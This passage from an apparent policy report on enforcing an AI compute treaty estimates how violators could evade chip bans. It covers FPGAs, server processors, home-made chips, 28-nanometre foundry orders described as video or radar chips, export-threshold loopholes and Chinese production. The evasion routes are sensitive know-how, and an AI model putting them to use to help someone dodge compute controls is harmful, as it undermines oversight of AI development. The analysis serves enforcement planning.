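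The trade-off still matters for estimating the total gap. Suppose there are 100 undeclared sites with 16 H100s each. If they are all online, together they can perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP a year, before the losses of distributed training, but their traffic may reveal them. If they are all offline, they produce no traffic, but each would need about five years to reach the ceiling for a new model. Because the same chips cannot pose both threats at once, an estimate that added the danger from offline machines to the danger from many small connected ones would count them twice.

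Isolation hinders violators much less if they start with an existing model. Each of the 100 offline sites could retrain a downloaded model past the treaty's limit in about six months, without help from the others. The sites could also run copies of the model independently, and for that purpose their capacity does add up.

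## Could FPGAs and other general-purpose chips replace banned AI chips?

If a ban took AI chips off the market, violators could turn to general-purpose chips that do the same arithmetic more slowly. FPGAs are the hardest of these to supervise, because passing an attestation check does not show what the owner has configured them to do.

### How an FPGA works

Most chips leave the factory with fixed circuits. An FPGA leaves it with a grid of general-purpose parts and a network of switches that can connect them in many different ways. AMD's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2026) describes the main parts:

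- Logic blocks contain small look-up tables with six inputs. Six inputs have 64 possible combinations, and the table stores one output bit for each, so it can imitate any logical function of six inputs.
- Arithmetic blocks multiply and add numbers. They are fixed circuits, and much faster than a multiplier built from look-up tables.
- Memory blocks keep data on the chip, close to the circuits that use it.

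Design software turns the owner's circuit into a configuration file, which sets every table and switch. A controller on the chip loads the file at start-up, and loading a different file produces a different circuit. AMD's V80 data-centre card has 2.6 million look-up tables, 10,848 arithmetic blocks and about 84 megabytes of on-chip memory.

### Proving which circuit is loaded

An FPGA can prove to a remote verifier which configuration file it is using. In *ShEF* (2021), a design for cloud data centres, the chip signs a report with a key that identifies it as genuine. The company that designed the circuit checks the signature and a fingerprint of the chip's security software, then releases the key that decrypts the configuration file. *Post-Quantum and Blockchain-Based Attestation for Trusted FPGAs in B5G Networks* (2025) describes a similar protocol for mobile networks. Commercial chips already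 have many of the parts these protocols need, such as the security processor in Altera's *Agilex 7 M-Series*, which authenticates configuration files and supports attestation.

The verifier still has to judge what the circuit computes, and even a full copy of the file may not be enough to do so. The file might describe a small programmable processor, whose use depends on software loaded later. Altera's chips also let the owner replace part of the circuit while the rest keeps running, so a fingerprint taken at start-up can go out of date. Owners would also resist handing over their designs, since the encryption exists partly to keep the circuit secret from outsiders.

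A manufacturer could instead meter the arithmetic blocks, whatever circuit they belong to, but this would undercount some AI work. In *LUT-LLM*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on a V80 mostly by looking up stored results, which cut the arithmetic to a quarter.

### How many FPGAs equal 16 H100s

The table compares two of the strongest FPGAs with an H100 and Nvidia's top gaming card. AMD's rates come from its *Versal HBM Series Product Brief*, and the gaming card's come from *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* and StorageReview's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Review*. Nvidia quotes the H100's rates for calculations that skip zeros, so the table halves them. The H100's price is the draft treaty's $500,000 divided by 16.

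| | H100 | Altera Agilex 7 M-Series | AMD V80 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | 990 | 37 | 17.5 | 210 |
| 8-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 89 | 75 | 838 |
| Fast memory | 80 GB | 32 GB | 32 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 3.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.79 |
| Maximum power | 700 W | Depends on the board | 190 W | 575 W |
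| Price | $31,000 | Varies | $9,495 | $1,999 at launch |

AMD gives a single floating-point rate for the V80, and the table uses it for 16-bit work. AMD's Premium series has chips with up to a third more arithmetic blocks than the V80, but they lack its fast memory inside the package.

How many cards it takes to match 16 H100s, the draft treaty's registration limit, depends on what the owner needs most.

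| What the cards have to match | V80s | Cost | Power | RTX 5090s | Cost at launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 905 | $8.6 million | 172 kW | 76 | $152,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 422 | $4.0 million | 80 kW | 38 | $76,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 66 | $630,000 | 13 kW | 30 | $60,000 |
| Memory size | 40 | $380,000 | 8 kW | 40 | $80,000 |

For 16-bit arithmetic, the usual choice in training, V80s cost about 17 times as much as the H100s they replace and more than 50 times as much as gaming cards. The same work would take roughly 430 of Altera's chips, which is better but still far from competitive. Someone who wanted to train a model and couldn't get AI chips would buy gaming cards before FPGAs, even if the cards sold for three times their launch price.

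FPGAs usually perform worse than these rates suggest. The V80 reaches its peak only if every arithmetic block works about 800 million times a second. The design in *SwiftKV* (2026) runs on an older AMD card at 225 million cycles a second and uses 4,518 arithmetic blocks.

FPGAs compare much better on memory bandwidth. 66 V80s have about the same bandwidth as 16 H100s, cost only slightly more and use about the same power. Bandwidth matters for running models because, to write one token for one user, the machine has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory and spends little time on arithmetic.

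### Running models on FPGAs

*SwiftKV* runs Llama 2 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on a card that can read 460 gigabytes per second from memory. Most of the parameters are stored in four bits each, so the model takes up about 3.5 gigabytes. The card's memory bandwidth would allow at most about 130 tokens per second, and *SwiftKV* achieves 81.5 using 34 watts.

Companies have run neural networks on FPGAs for years. Microsoft's Project Brainwave did so for the Bing search engine, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). A 2025 press release from Altera quotes a claim that its chips run language models with 3.5 times the performance per dollar of leading GPUs, but sellers choose comparisons that favour their products.

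*FlexLLM* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared two AMD cards with Nvidia's A100, though the results for one of them, the V80, are projections. Another comparison, by He and colleagues, was between their table-based design and GPUs. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) tested a model built for energy-efficient hardware against an RTX 5090, and *Cruella* (2026) tested several models against an A40, a data-centre card from 2020.

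| Work | FPGA speed relative to GPU | Energy efficiency relative to GPU | Number formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, older U280 card | 1.3× | 3.1× | 4-bit on FPGA, 16-bit on GPU |
| Zhang and colleagues, V80 (projected) | 4.7× | 4.1× | 4-bit on FPGA, 16-bit on GPU |
| He and colleagues, V80 | 1.1–3.3× | 3.1–6.6× | Stored tables on FPGA |
| *SymbolicLight V2* | 1.6× | 9× | Integers on FPGA, 32-bit on GPU |
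| *Cruella* | About 0.4× | 1.2–1.75× | Same 4-bit weights on both |

*Cruella* makes the fairest comparison because both chips read the same compressed weights, and in that comparison the six-year-old GPU is faster. The 0.4 is calculated from the paper's other results. The A40 drew 4.7 times the power but used only 1.75 times the energy per token, so it must have been about 2.7 times as fast. Much of the FPGAs' lead in the other rows probably comes from smaller number formats, which GPUs can use too.

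These tests also mostly involve serving one request at a time. A GPU that handles many requests together reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them, so it can use more of its much greater arithmetic capacity. An FPGA has little spare capacity to use this way. A violator running thousands of copies of a model would therefore lose most of the FPGA's advantage.

Designing the circuit used to be another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues report that hand-written designs can exceed 100,000 lines of code and often take one to two years to develop. They built a complete system in under two months with about 1,000 lines, using their library of ready-made parts.

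### Training on FPGAs

The published training work is on a much smaller scale. *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes what it calls the first system to train a transformer on an FPGA. The largest model took up 93.5 megabytes, or about 23 million parameters, less than a three-thousandth of the size of Covenant-72B. Mathematical compression allowed training to fit in the chip's own memory, and it used as little as a quarter of the energy that a gaming card used to train the same compressed model. *NeuronFabric* (2026) describes plans to train a model with just 334,000 parameters on an FPGA but reports no hardware measurements yet.

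Tian and colleagues explain that training is harder than running a model because the chip must also work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, update each one, and keep intermediate results in memory until it has finished. Training also depends more on arithmetic than on bandwidth, and it usually needs more precise number formats than the four-bit ones that make FPGAs look fast.

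Few people have tried to train large models on FPGAs, partly because anyone who may lawfully train one can buy or rent GPUs. A ban would give violators a motive to try, but they would still face the same hardware limits. Replacing the 80 H100s needed for 10^24 FLOP in a year would take about 4,500 V80s, which would cost $43 million and draw 860 kilowatts. Retraining an existing model up to the treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP would take about 450 cards and $4.3 million.

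### What happened in Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete to compute one fixed function as often as possible, so they switch quickly to whatever hardware does it most cheaply. They began on ordinary processors in 2009 and moved to graphics cards in 2010. FPGAs became popular in 2011, when they did very roughly ten times as many calculations per unit of electricity as graphics cards. The first dedicated mining chips reached customers in early 2013, and FPGAs, which had been the most efficient option for about two years, soon became uneconomic.

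Mining suited FPGAs unusually well because the calculation is short, never changes and needs almost no memory. Dedicated chips still replaced FPGAs as soon as demand justified the cost of designing them. Small companies were able to produce these chips by hiring a foundry.

AI has already taken that last step. Graphics cards in 2011 had no special circuits for Bitcoin's function, but Nvidia's data-centre chips have had circuits for AI's main operation since 2017. If AI chips were removed from sale, violators would have to go back a step, and they would turn to gaming cards, which contain similar circuits, before FPGAs. If a ban also restricted gaming cards, FPGAs would become more attractive.

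### Existing export thresholds

US export rules cover large FPGAs under two entries in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026). The older entry, 3A001.a.7, applies to an FPGA that has more than 700 digital inputs and outputs, or whose high-speed links can carry at least 500 gigabits per second in one direction. The V80's links total about 5,600 gigabits per second, about 11 times the threshold. Neither criterion measures how much arithmetic the chip can do. A 2001 version of the rule, preserved at cr.yp.to, used the number of logic gates and their speed.

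The newer entry, 3A090, targets AI chips and names field-programmable devices among the types it covers. It uses this formula:

total processing performance = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions × bit length

The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as manufacturers usually do. The main threshold is 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800, Altera's chip about 710 and the V80 only 600. A chip that scores at least 1,600 can also be covered if its performance per square millimetre is high enough, though chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt below 4,800.

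FPGAs with added AI circuits come closer to matching AI chips. AMD's *Versal AI Core Product Selection Guide* (2022) lists one chip, the VC2802, at 202 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a tenth of an H100's rate. That gives a score of 1,616, but the rule counts the highest score in any number format, and the chip's rate for mixed 8-bit and 4-bit numbers would double that score. These hybrids could matter more than plain FPGAs if manufacturers keep enlarging the AI section. However, that section is a fixed circuit, so a mandate could require it to include a meter or a lock.

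Thresholds based only on arithmetic speed leave one loophole. A site with 422 V80s has the 8-bit computing rate of 16 H100s, but the memory bandwidth of about 103 H100s and the memory capacity of about 169. It could stay at the registration limit and run large models much faster than 16 H100s would. At $4 million, this would be an expensive way to avoid registration, and Rahman's proposal to count memory as well as speed would remove the advantage.

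Export rules also do not restrict domestic buyers. DigiKey's product page, *A-V80-P64G-PQ-G*, listed the V80 at about €9,000, with 41 in stock. Together, those 41 would match one and a half H100s at 8-bit precision. An order for several hundred would stand out if sellers had to report it.

### How many large FPGAs exist

Most of the world's large FPGAs come from AMD, which bought the FPGA pioneer Xilinx in 2022, and Altera, formerly part of Intel. Lattice and Microchip, also American, focus on smaller ones. China's main makers are Pango Microsystems, Fudan Microelectronics, Anlogic and Gowin, which mostly sell smaller chips made on older process nodes.

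These companies do not break down their sales by chip size, so any count rests on assumptions. Suppose that FPGA sales come to $7 billion a year and that a tenth of that is spent on large chips at an average of $5,000. That makes 140,000 large chips a year. If the other chips cost $30 on average, there are about 210 million of them, and fewer than one FPGA in a thousand is large enough to matter. Ten years of such sales would leave 1.4 million large FPGAs in use. Many are older than the V80, so one-sixtieth of an H100 each is a reasonable average, which puts the total at about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

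The true figure could be five times higher or lower. Even 115,000 would be about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for the AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and around 0.2% of the world's AI compute today. The stock is also scattered across telephone networks, military equipment and laboratories that test new chip designs, and is often soldered into larger machines.

A much simpler calculation gives a similar result for new supply. Spending all $7 billion on V80s at the list price would provide 28,000 H100-equivalents a year at 8-bit precision. Broadcom recently shipped that much TPU capacity in less than two days. FPGAs are therefore a small gap in the ban for training, and a somewhat larger one for running existing models.

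### Server processors

Ordinary server processors are a bigger reserve of computing power. Since 2023, Intel's server chips have included circuits that multiply tables of numbers, as AI chips do. Each core can perform 1,024 operations per clock cycle at 16-bit precision. A top model with 128 cores running at 2 billion cycles per second could in theory reach 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, about a quarter of an H100 and 15 times a V80. About 60 of these processors would match 16 H100s. At more than $10,000 each, they would cost at least $600,000.

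Most servers are much slower. If 100 million server processors are in use and each performs 5 to 20 trillion operations per second, together they equal 0.5 to 2 million H100s, at least 20 times the central estimate for FPGAs. Servers also have plenty of memory, and one with a terabyte could hold the working values for a model of about 70 billion parameters, although ordinary memory is slower than an AI chip's.

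At 40% utilization, about 300 top server processors could perform 10^24 FLOP in a year. They would fill 150 two-processor servers, and many universities and companies already own that many for other work. No government could ban server processors, because banks, hospitals and most of the internet run on them, and attesting their software would raise the same problem as attesting an FPGA's configuration file. Enforcers would do better to look for large groups of recent server processors running at full load for months, and to leave scattered FPGAs alone.

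## Could individuals or small workshops make their own AI chips?

A chip made in a garage or small workshop would have none of the locks and meters that a ban could require in commercial chips. People do make chips this way, but the best published ones have about 1,000 transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion. Regulators should worry more about small companies that design an AI chip and pay a commercial foundry to make it under a false description.

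### The steps and their machines

Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, divide the work into design, fabrication and packaging. In more detail:

1. Designers describe the circuit in code, and software turns it into a physical layout for one factory's process. A leading AI chip takes a year or longer to design.
2. Specialists make the masks, a set of stencils that each hold the pattern for one layer.
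3. The factory coats a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. Ultraviolet light shines through a mask, a developer washes part of the resist away, and chemicals or plasma etch the material underneath.
4. The factory repeats this layer by layer, adds impurities that change how the silicon conducts, and builds the metal wiring on top. The whole process takes hundreds of steps.
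5. A packaging plant cuts the wafer into chips, tests them and connects the good ones to other parts, such as memory.

The printing in step 3, called lithography, needs the rarest machines. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, the newest kind, costs $180 million and comes only from ASML, according to LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*. Older optical machines print features down to 38 nanometres and can reach the 7-nanometre node by patterning a layer several times. The H100 is made with a newer process that uses EUV.

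Printing fine patterns is not enough to make equally fine chips. MIT Lincoln Laboratory offers electron-beam writing at 4 nanometres, but its factory, which it describes as the US government's most capable foundry, makes chips at 90 nanometres.

### What small makers have achieved

Sam Zeloof made a chip with six transistors in a garage in 2018, while still at high school. *Second IC :)* describes its successor, which has 100 transistors with features of 10 micrometres (10,000 nanometres) and uses the same technology as Intel's first processor. Zeloof avoided several difficult steps by buying wafers that already carried the most delicate layers. Photoresist was the only important chemical that was hard to get, because suppliers do not ship it to private addresses.

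Hacker Fab, a project that began at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023, publishes designs for cheap chipmaking equipment. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025) describes its printing machine, which uses a projector instead of masks and costs about $3,000 to build. The machine prints features of 2 micrometres, and the project has used it to make hundreds of devices, including transistors with 5-micrometre gates. A complete laboratory cost about $70,000 (Hacker Fab, *HackerFab the opensource semiconductor fab*, 2023). The project's stated goal is still modest, a laboratory for under $10,000 that can make 1,000-transistor chips (Hacker Fab, 2024).

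Japan's Minimal Fab is a commercial system that processes wafers 12.5 millimetres across and needs no clean room. Yokogawa's *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production* reports a working circuit of about 1,000 transistors, made for Japan's space agency in 2021. A production line costs from a few hundred million to several billion yen, or very roughly $2 million to $30 million. The smallest features the system can print are about 5 micrometres, and some products need extra steps at ordinary factories, according to Frost & Sullivan's *Minimal Fab Technology*.

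In 2026 a hobbyist known as Dr. Semiconductor made computer memory in a garden shed. It had 20 cells, each storing one bit, according to SlashGear's *This YouTuber Made Computer RAM At Home*.

| Maker | Year | Largest working circuit | Feature size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeloof, first chip | 2018 | 6 transistors | Not comparable (older gate design) |
| Zeloof, second chip | 2021 | 100 transistors | 10 µm |
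| Yokogawa, on Minimal Fab | 2021 | About 1,000 transistors | About 5 µm |
| Hacker Fab | 2025–26 | Individual transistors | 5 µm |
| Dr. Semiconductor | 2026 | 20 memory cells | Micrometres |
| Nvidia H100, for comparison | 2022 | 80 billion transistors | 5-nanometre class |

These makers could not match an H100 just by making more of the transistors they make now. Intel's first processor had 2,200 transistors on about 12 square millimetres. At that density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover 440 square metres, more than a tennis court. Hacker Fab's smaller transistors might cut that area to a quarter, but its machine takes eight seconds to expose each 0.6 square millimetres, so printing a single layer would take about 46 years.

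Defects are an even harder problem. If each transistor works with probability p, and a chip needs all n of them, then

share of chips that work = p^n

Zeloof made 15 chips and knew of at least one that worked completely. If only one in 15 worked, about 97.3% of the transistors were good. At that rate, only one 1,000-transistor chip in nearly 600 billion would work. The true rate may have been better, because testing was unfinished. Yokogawa has since got 1,000 transistors to work together, and large chips have spare parts that can replace faulty ones. Even so, a chip with billions of transistors needs a failure rate millions of times lower than is achievable in a garage.

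Two American start-ups sell or plan to sell small chip factories. InchFab's factories cost $5 million to $15 million and use wafers about 10 centimetres across, according to TechRadar's *'Just imagine what could get done'*. InchFab's customers mostly make sensors, medical devices and aerospace parts, and its founder calls lithography the main limitation.

The other, Fab2, was called Atomic Semi until 2026. Zeloof founded it with the chip designer Jim Keller in 2022, and it plans to mass-produce factories that print with electron beams. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* (2026), it has around 84 employees and three sites, and its method is too slow for anything beyond prototypes and small runs. The article also credits Zeloof with making 300-nanometre features in his garage, but Zeloof himself reported 10-micrometre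 features for the working transistors.

### An H100 made with old technology

Many simpler chips can do the same arithmetic as the H100, so a violator does not need to copy it. Factories around the world still run older processes that do not use EUV.

Google's first TPU, which it began using in 2015, is a good test case. The chip was made on a 28-nanometre process, measured at most 331 square millimetres and was rated at 75 watts. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion per second, so about 22 of these TPUs would match its 8-bit throughput.

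At 130 nanometres, the same design's features would be 4.6 times as wide, so each circuit would take up about 22 times the area. If the chip also ran 4.6 times slower, it would take 100 times as much silicon to reach the same overall speed. The power figure below assumes that each operation would use eight times the energy.

| | H100 | 28 nm | 130 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per H100-equivalent | 1 | 22 | 2,150 |
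| Silicon area | 8 cm² | 71 cm² | 7,100 cm² |
| Power | 0.7 kW | 1.6 kW | 13 kW |
| Cost of finished silicon | $360 | $500 | $61,000 |
| **For 16 H100-equivalents** | | | |
| Chips | 16 | 344 | 34,000 |
| Power | 11 kW | 26 kW | 210 kW |
| Cost of finished silicon | $5,800 | $7,800 | $1 million |

The H100's silicon cost is based on a modelled price of about $17,000 for a 5-nanometre wafer, from CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*. The other columns assume $3,000 for a 28-nanometre wafer and $1,500 for a smaller 130-nanometre one. Every column assumes that three-quarters of the chips work. None of the costs include design, masks, memory or packaging. A full set of 28-nanometre masks costs more than $1.1 million, according to Northwest AI Hub (2026).

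In a 2020 report, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, concluded that using older AI chips raises overall costs at least tenfold, mostly through electricity. But a violator who wants only 16 H100-equivalents could easily pay for 26 kilowatts of power, which would cost about $23,000 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

The example makes the old process look better than it is, because Google's first TPU handled only whole numbers and could run models but not train them. Circuits for training take more space, perhaps two or three times as much. Even then, 28-nanometre silicon would still be cheap if a commercial factory made it.

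### Memory and packaging

A processor also needs memory to supply it with data. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips joined by vertical wires through the silicon. TSMC uses a packaging method called CoWoS to mount these stacks beside the processor on a shared base that carries many short connections. The H100's 80 gigabytes of memory hold 640 billion bits, compared with the 20 bits from the garden shed.

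A small producer would therefore have to buy memory, and ordinary memory is much slower. Google's first TPU could read only 34 gigabytes per second from memory. Twenty-two of them would have less than a quarter of an H100's memory bandwidth, and matching it would take about 100. Newer ordinary memory is several times faster, so a modern design on the same process would need fewer chips, but it would still be at a disadvantage in running large models.

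One possible alternative to HBM is to build memory directly on top of the processor. In December 2025, four American universities and the foundry SkyWater presented such a chip. Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025) reports speed gains of around ten times. Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* describes the vertical connections that carry data between the chip's layers. If the method matures, chips from older factories could become more useful for AI. It would not help someone working in a garage, since the researchers needed a commercial foundry to make the chip.

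### Printing without masks

A small producer would save money by printing without masks. The finest maskless method draws the pattern directly with a beam of electrons, and the time this takes follows from

writing time = dose × area written / beam current

where the dose is the electric charge that each square centimetre of resist needs. Suppose the dose is 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the beam carries 10 nanoamperes, and the pattern covers 30% of the surface. One layer on a standard 300-millimetre wafer would then take 25 days. If a 28-nanometre chip has 40 layers, printing enough TPUs to match a single H100 would take about 100 days, even if every chip worked. Matching 16 would take more than four years.

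Several companies speed this up by using many beams. LaPedus reports that Multibeam's newest machine has about 18 beams and is ten times as productive as a single-beam tool. SecureFoundry, another American company, uses 65,000 beams and says it patterned a 100-millimetre wafer in 15 minutes, according to Yole Group's *Secure foundry redefines chipmaking with hyper beam array (HBA) lithography system*. A laser writer described in NIST's *NanoFab Tool* is as fast but makes much coarser patterns. The table converts all the speeds to the area of a 300-millimetre wafer, although some of these machines cannot hold one.

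| Method | Finest features | Wafers per hour, one layer |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner, with masks | 13 nm | About 200 |
| SecureFoundry, 65,000 electron beams | 22–65 nm nodes | 0.4 |
| Laser writer at NIST | 1 µm | 0.4 |
| Multibeam, about 18 electron beams | 30 nm | 0.02 |
| Hacker Fab's projector | 2 µm | 0.004 |
| Single electron beam | Below 5 nm | 0.002 |

SecureFoundry's machine is far slower than an EUV scanner, but a violator doesn't need mass production. At 0.4 wafers per hour, printing a wafer's 40 layers would take about four days, and each finished wafer would hold about 130 working TPUs. One machine running all year could print chips with the combined computing power of about 600 H100s. This is an optimistic reading of a vendor's figure, and the 15-minute test may have used a coarser pattern than a 28-nanometre chip requires. The company also operates its machines only in its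 own secure facilities in the United States.

Small workshops would matter only if they became able to buy and run a machine of this kind. They would also need similarly precise etching, deposition and polishing equipment, a defect rate low enough to make chips with a billion or more transistors, and a source of fast memory. Fab2's plan to sell complete factories is the most direct attempt to combine all the production steps in one package. If it succeeds, an overseer would have to track who buys the factories.

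Another start-up, Substrate, promises to match EUV lithography at a tenth of the cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators*. A machine that depends on a particle accelerator could help a new chipmaker or a government, but it is well beyond the means of a workshop.

### AI makes design easier

Designing a chip used to be almost as great an obstacle for small groups as manufacturing one. That is changing, because engineers describe circuits in code and AI models have become very good at writing code. In 2023, researchers at New York University had GPT-4 design a small 8-bit processor in conversation with an engineer. NYU Tandon's *Chips for the Rest of Us* describes a teaching programme there that aims to attract researchers from outside engineering to chip design within five years.

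Free software already automates much of the later work. A student team at the University of Toronto reports in IEEE UofT ASIC's *SimProc* that the path from code to finished layout was almost entirely automatic. The team designed a simple processor with 64 bytes of memory, far less complex than an AI accelerator.

The main effect of better design tools on a ban would be that more people could send a foundry a plausible design for an AI chip. The tools do not help anyone etch silicon or reduce defects.

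### Orders under a false description

Many small designers already use commercial factories through shared production runs, which split the cost of masks and wafers. Tiny Tapeout, the best-known service for beginners, sent 12 chips, each combining many customers' designs, to three factories in 2025, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2025). A run on SkyWater's 130-nanometre process closed in May 2026. One earlier run cost €50 per tile, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Customer FAQs*. The Toronto processor took up four tiles.

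Larger orders are also affordable. Wafer.space charges $7,000 for 1,000 chips on a 180-nanometre process and delivers in about three months, according to Circuit Digest's *Custom Silicon at 7 Dollars*. If each chip measures about 20 square millimetres, matching one H100 would take some 95,000 chips and cost $660,000. Processes this old are therefore a poor route to AI hardware, and hobbyists' designs don't need close screening.

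A private order at 28 nanometres is more serious. Foundries commonly process wafers in batches of 25. By the estimates above, one batch would yield about 3,300 TPUs, or 150 H100-equivalents, for $75,000 plus the cost of the masks. Even if circuits for training took three times the space, the batch would provide about 50 H100-equivalents, three times the draft treaty's registration limit. A customer could describe such a chip as a video or radar processor.

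Something similar appears to have happened with more advanced chips. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a processor matching one Sophgo had ordered turned up in a Huawei AI accelerator. US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei, and Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department told foundries to presume that chips made at 16 nanometres or below are restricted AI chips, unless the customer is approved or a trusted packaging company confirms a low transistor count.

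That presumption would not apply to the 28-nanometre example. The chip's speed would not attract attention either, because it scores 736 under the US export formula, well below the lowest threshold of 1,600. Screeners enforcing a ban would have to cover older processes and multiply each chip's speed by the number ordered.

Foundries are well placed to spot AI chip designs because they receive the complete layout. Unlike an FPGA, which can be reconfigured after it is made, the finished chip keeps the circuits that the foundry printed. AI accelerators typically contain large, regular grids of multipliers surrounded by memory, which software could flag for an engineer to examine. Some lawful chips contain similar grids, so the customer would need a chance to explain the order.

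Today's checks often have a different purpose. Circuit Digest explains that wafer.space checks whether a factory can make the design before passing it to the foundry GlobalFoundries. Northwest AI Hub is more selective and requires a clear plan from everyone who joins its 28-nanometre run. There are few services to supervise. *Tiny Tapeout Opens an IHP Shuttle for Your Open Source Chip Designs* reports that the 2025 closure of one of them, Efabless, disrupted Tiny Tapeout's production. Order screening could therefore cover much of this market quickly, but only at foundries whose governments enforce it.

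## What if a state outside the agreement makes its own chips?

A government can force a chipmaker to build in a meter or a lock only if the company is on its territory or depends on its country's machines, software or customers. The United States uses that kind of dependence to stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei. A chipmaker can ignore such a requirement if it is in a state outside the agreement and needs nothing from member states.

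### Who can make AI chips

Ansari reports that TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated advanced chip fabrication in 2023. They still do, but China's largest foundry, SMIC, now also makes AI processors in large numbers.

| Maker | Most advanced factories | Best process in production | Uses EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 2 nm class | Yes |
| Samsung | South Korea | 2 nm class | Yes |
| Intel | United States | 2 nm class | Yes |
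| SMIC, mainly for Huawei | China | 5–7 nm class | No |
| Older-process foundries | Germany, Singapore and elsewhere | Mostly 12–28 nm | No |
| Russian foundries | Russia | About 90 nm | No |

Japan's Rapidus plans to join the three leading chipmakers in 2027. Those three are based in the United States or in places that rely on it for security, so the size of the gap left by chips made outside the agreement depends mainly on whether China joins the agreement.

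### How much China produces

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output this year is about 23 million H100-equivalents. Memory currently limits Huawei more than processors do, so the table breaks down its output by type of memory. The last column is calculated from the chips' rated speeds.

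| Huawei chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Over two-fifths of this computing power depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Production will then depend on smuggling and two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and XMC.

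Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet and that Huawei ships it without naming a source. Prices also suggest a severe shortage. Huawei now quotes over $37,000 for a 950DT, up 20 to 50% in two months, according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026). The chip has about half an H100's speed, so the same computing power costs more than twice as much as with H100s.

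Other Chinese designers compete for the same supplies. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that SMIC's capacity and the supply of HBM could limit its output. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese production at about 80%, which would make the national total roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Without EUV, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes, and every pass adds cost and a chance of defects. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before 2030.

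Outsiders do not know how many of SMIC's chips work. Epoch AI uses an illustrative assumption that 70% of Huawei's phone processors, which measure 137 square millimetres, are good. If defects are spread evenly over the silicon, then

share of good chips = e^(−defects per unit area × chip area)

At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre processors would work, compared with 18% of the 665-square-millimetre pieces of silicon in Huawei's 910C and 35% of the 400-square-millimetre ones in the 950. This is probably why Huawei made them smaller.

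Low yields matter less to a state that wants to break the ban than to a company that has to make a profit. A standard wafer has room for about 140 of the smaller pieces. If 35% work, one wafer yields 25 finished chips, or about 12 H100-equivalents. The chips from seven wafers could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a year, and Huawei's output for 2026 could do about 11,000 times as much.

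These chips perform worse in practice than their rated speed suggests. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although its rated speed is about 80% of the H100's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Huawei chips, with Huawei's engineers helping on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. A country cut off from Nvidia would have to keep working on these problems, and would probably solve many of them.

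If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to produce around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. An optimistic scenario for Chinese memory gives 12 to 18 million in 2030. Epoch AI compares these numbers with Nvidia's because it is studying a race, but under a ban the absolute amount matters more. The high estimate of 18 million is as much as the world bought between 2022 and October 2025.

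### Progress on lithography

ASML lists 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, none of them in mainland China, according to *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, thinks the lack of these machines leaves China 10 to 15 years behind, according to the same site's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). Fouquet has a commercial reason to stress the size of the gap, because he wants to keep selling China older machines.

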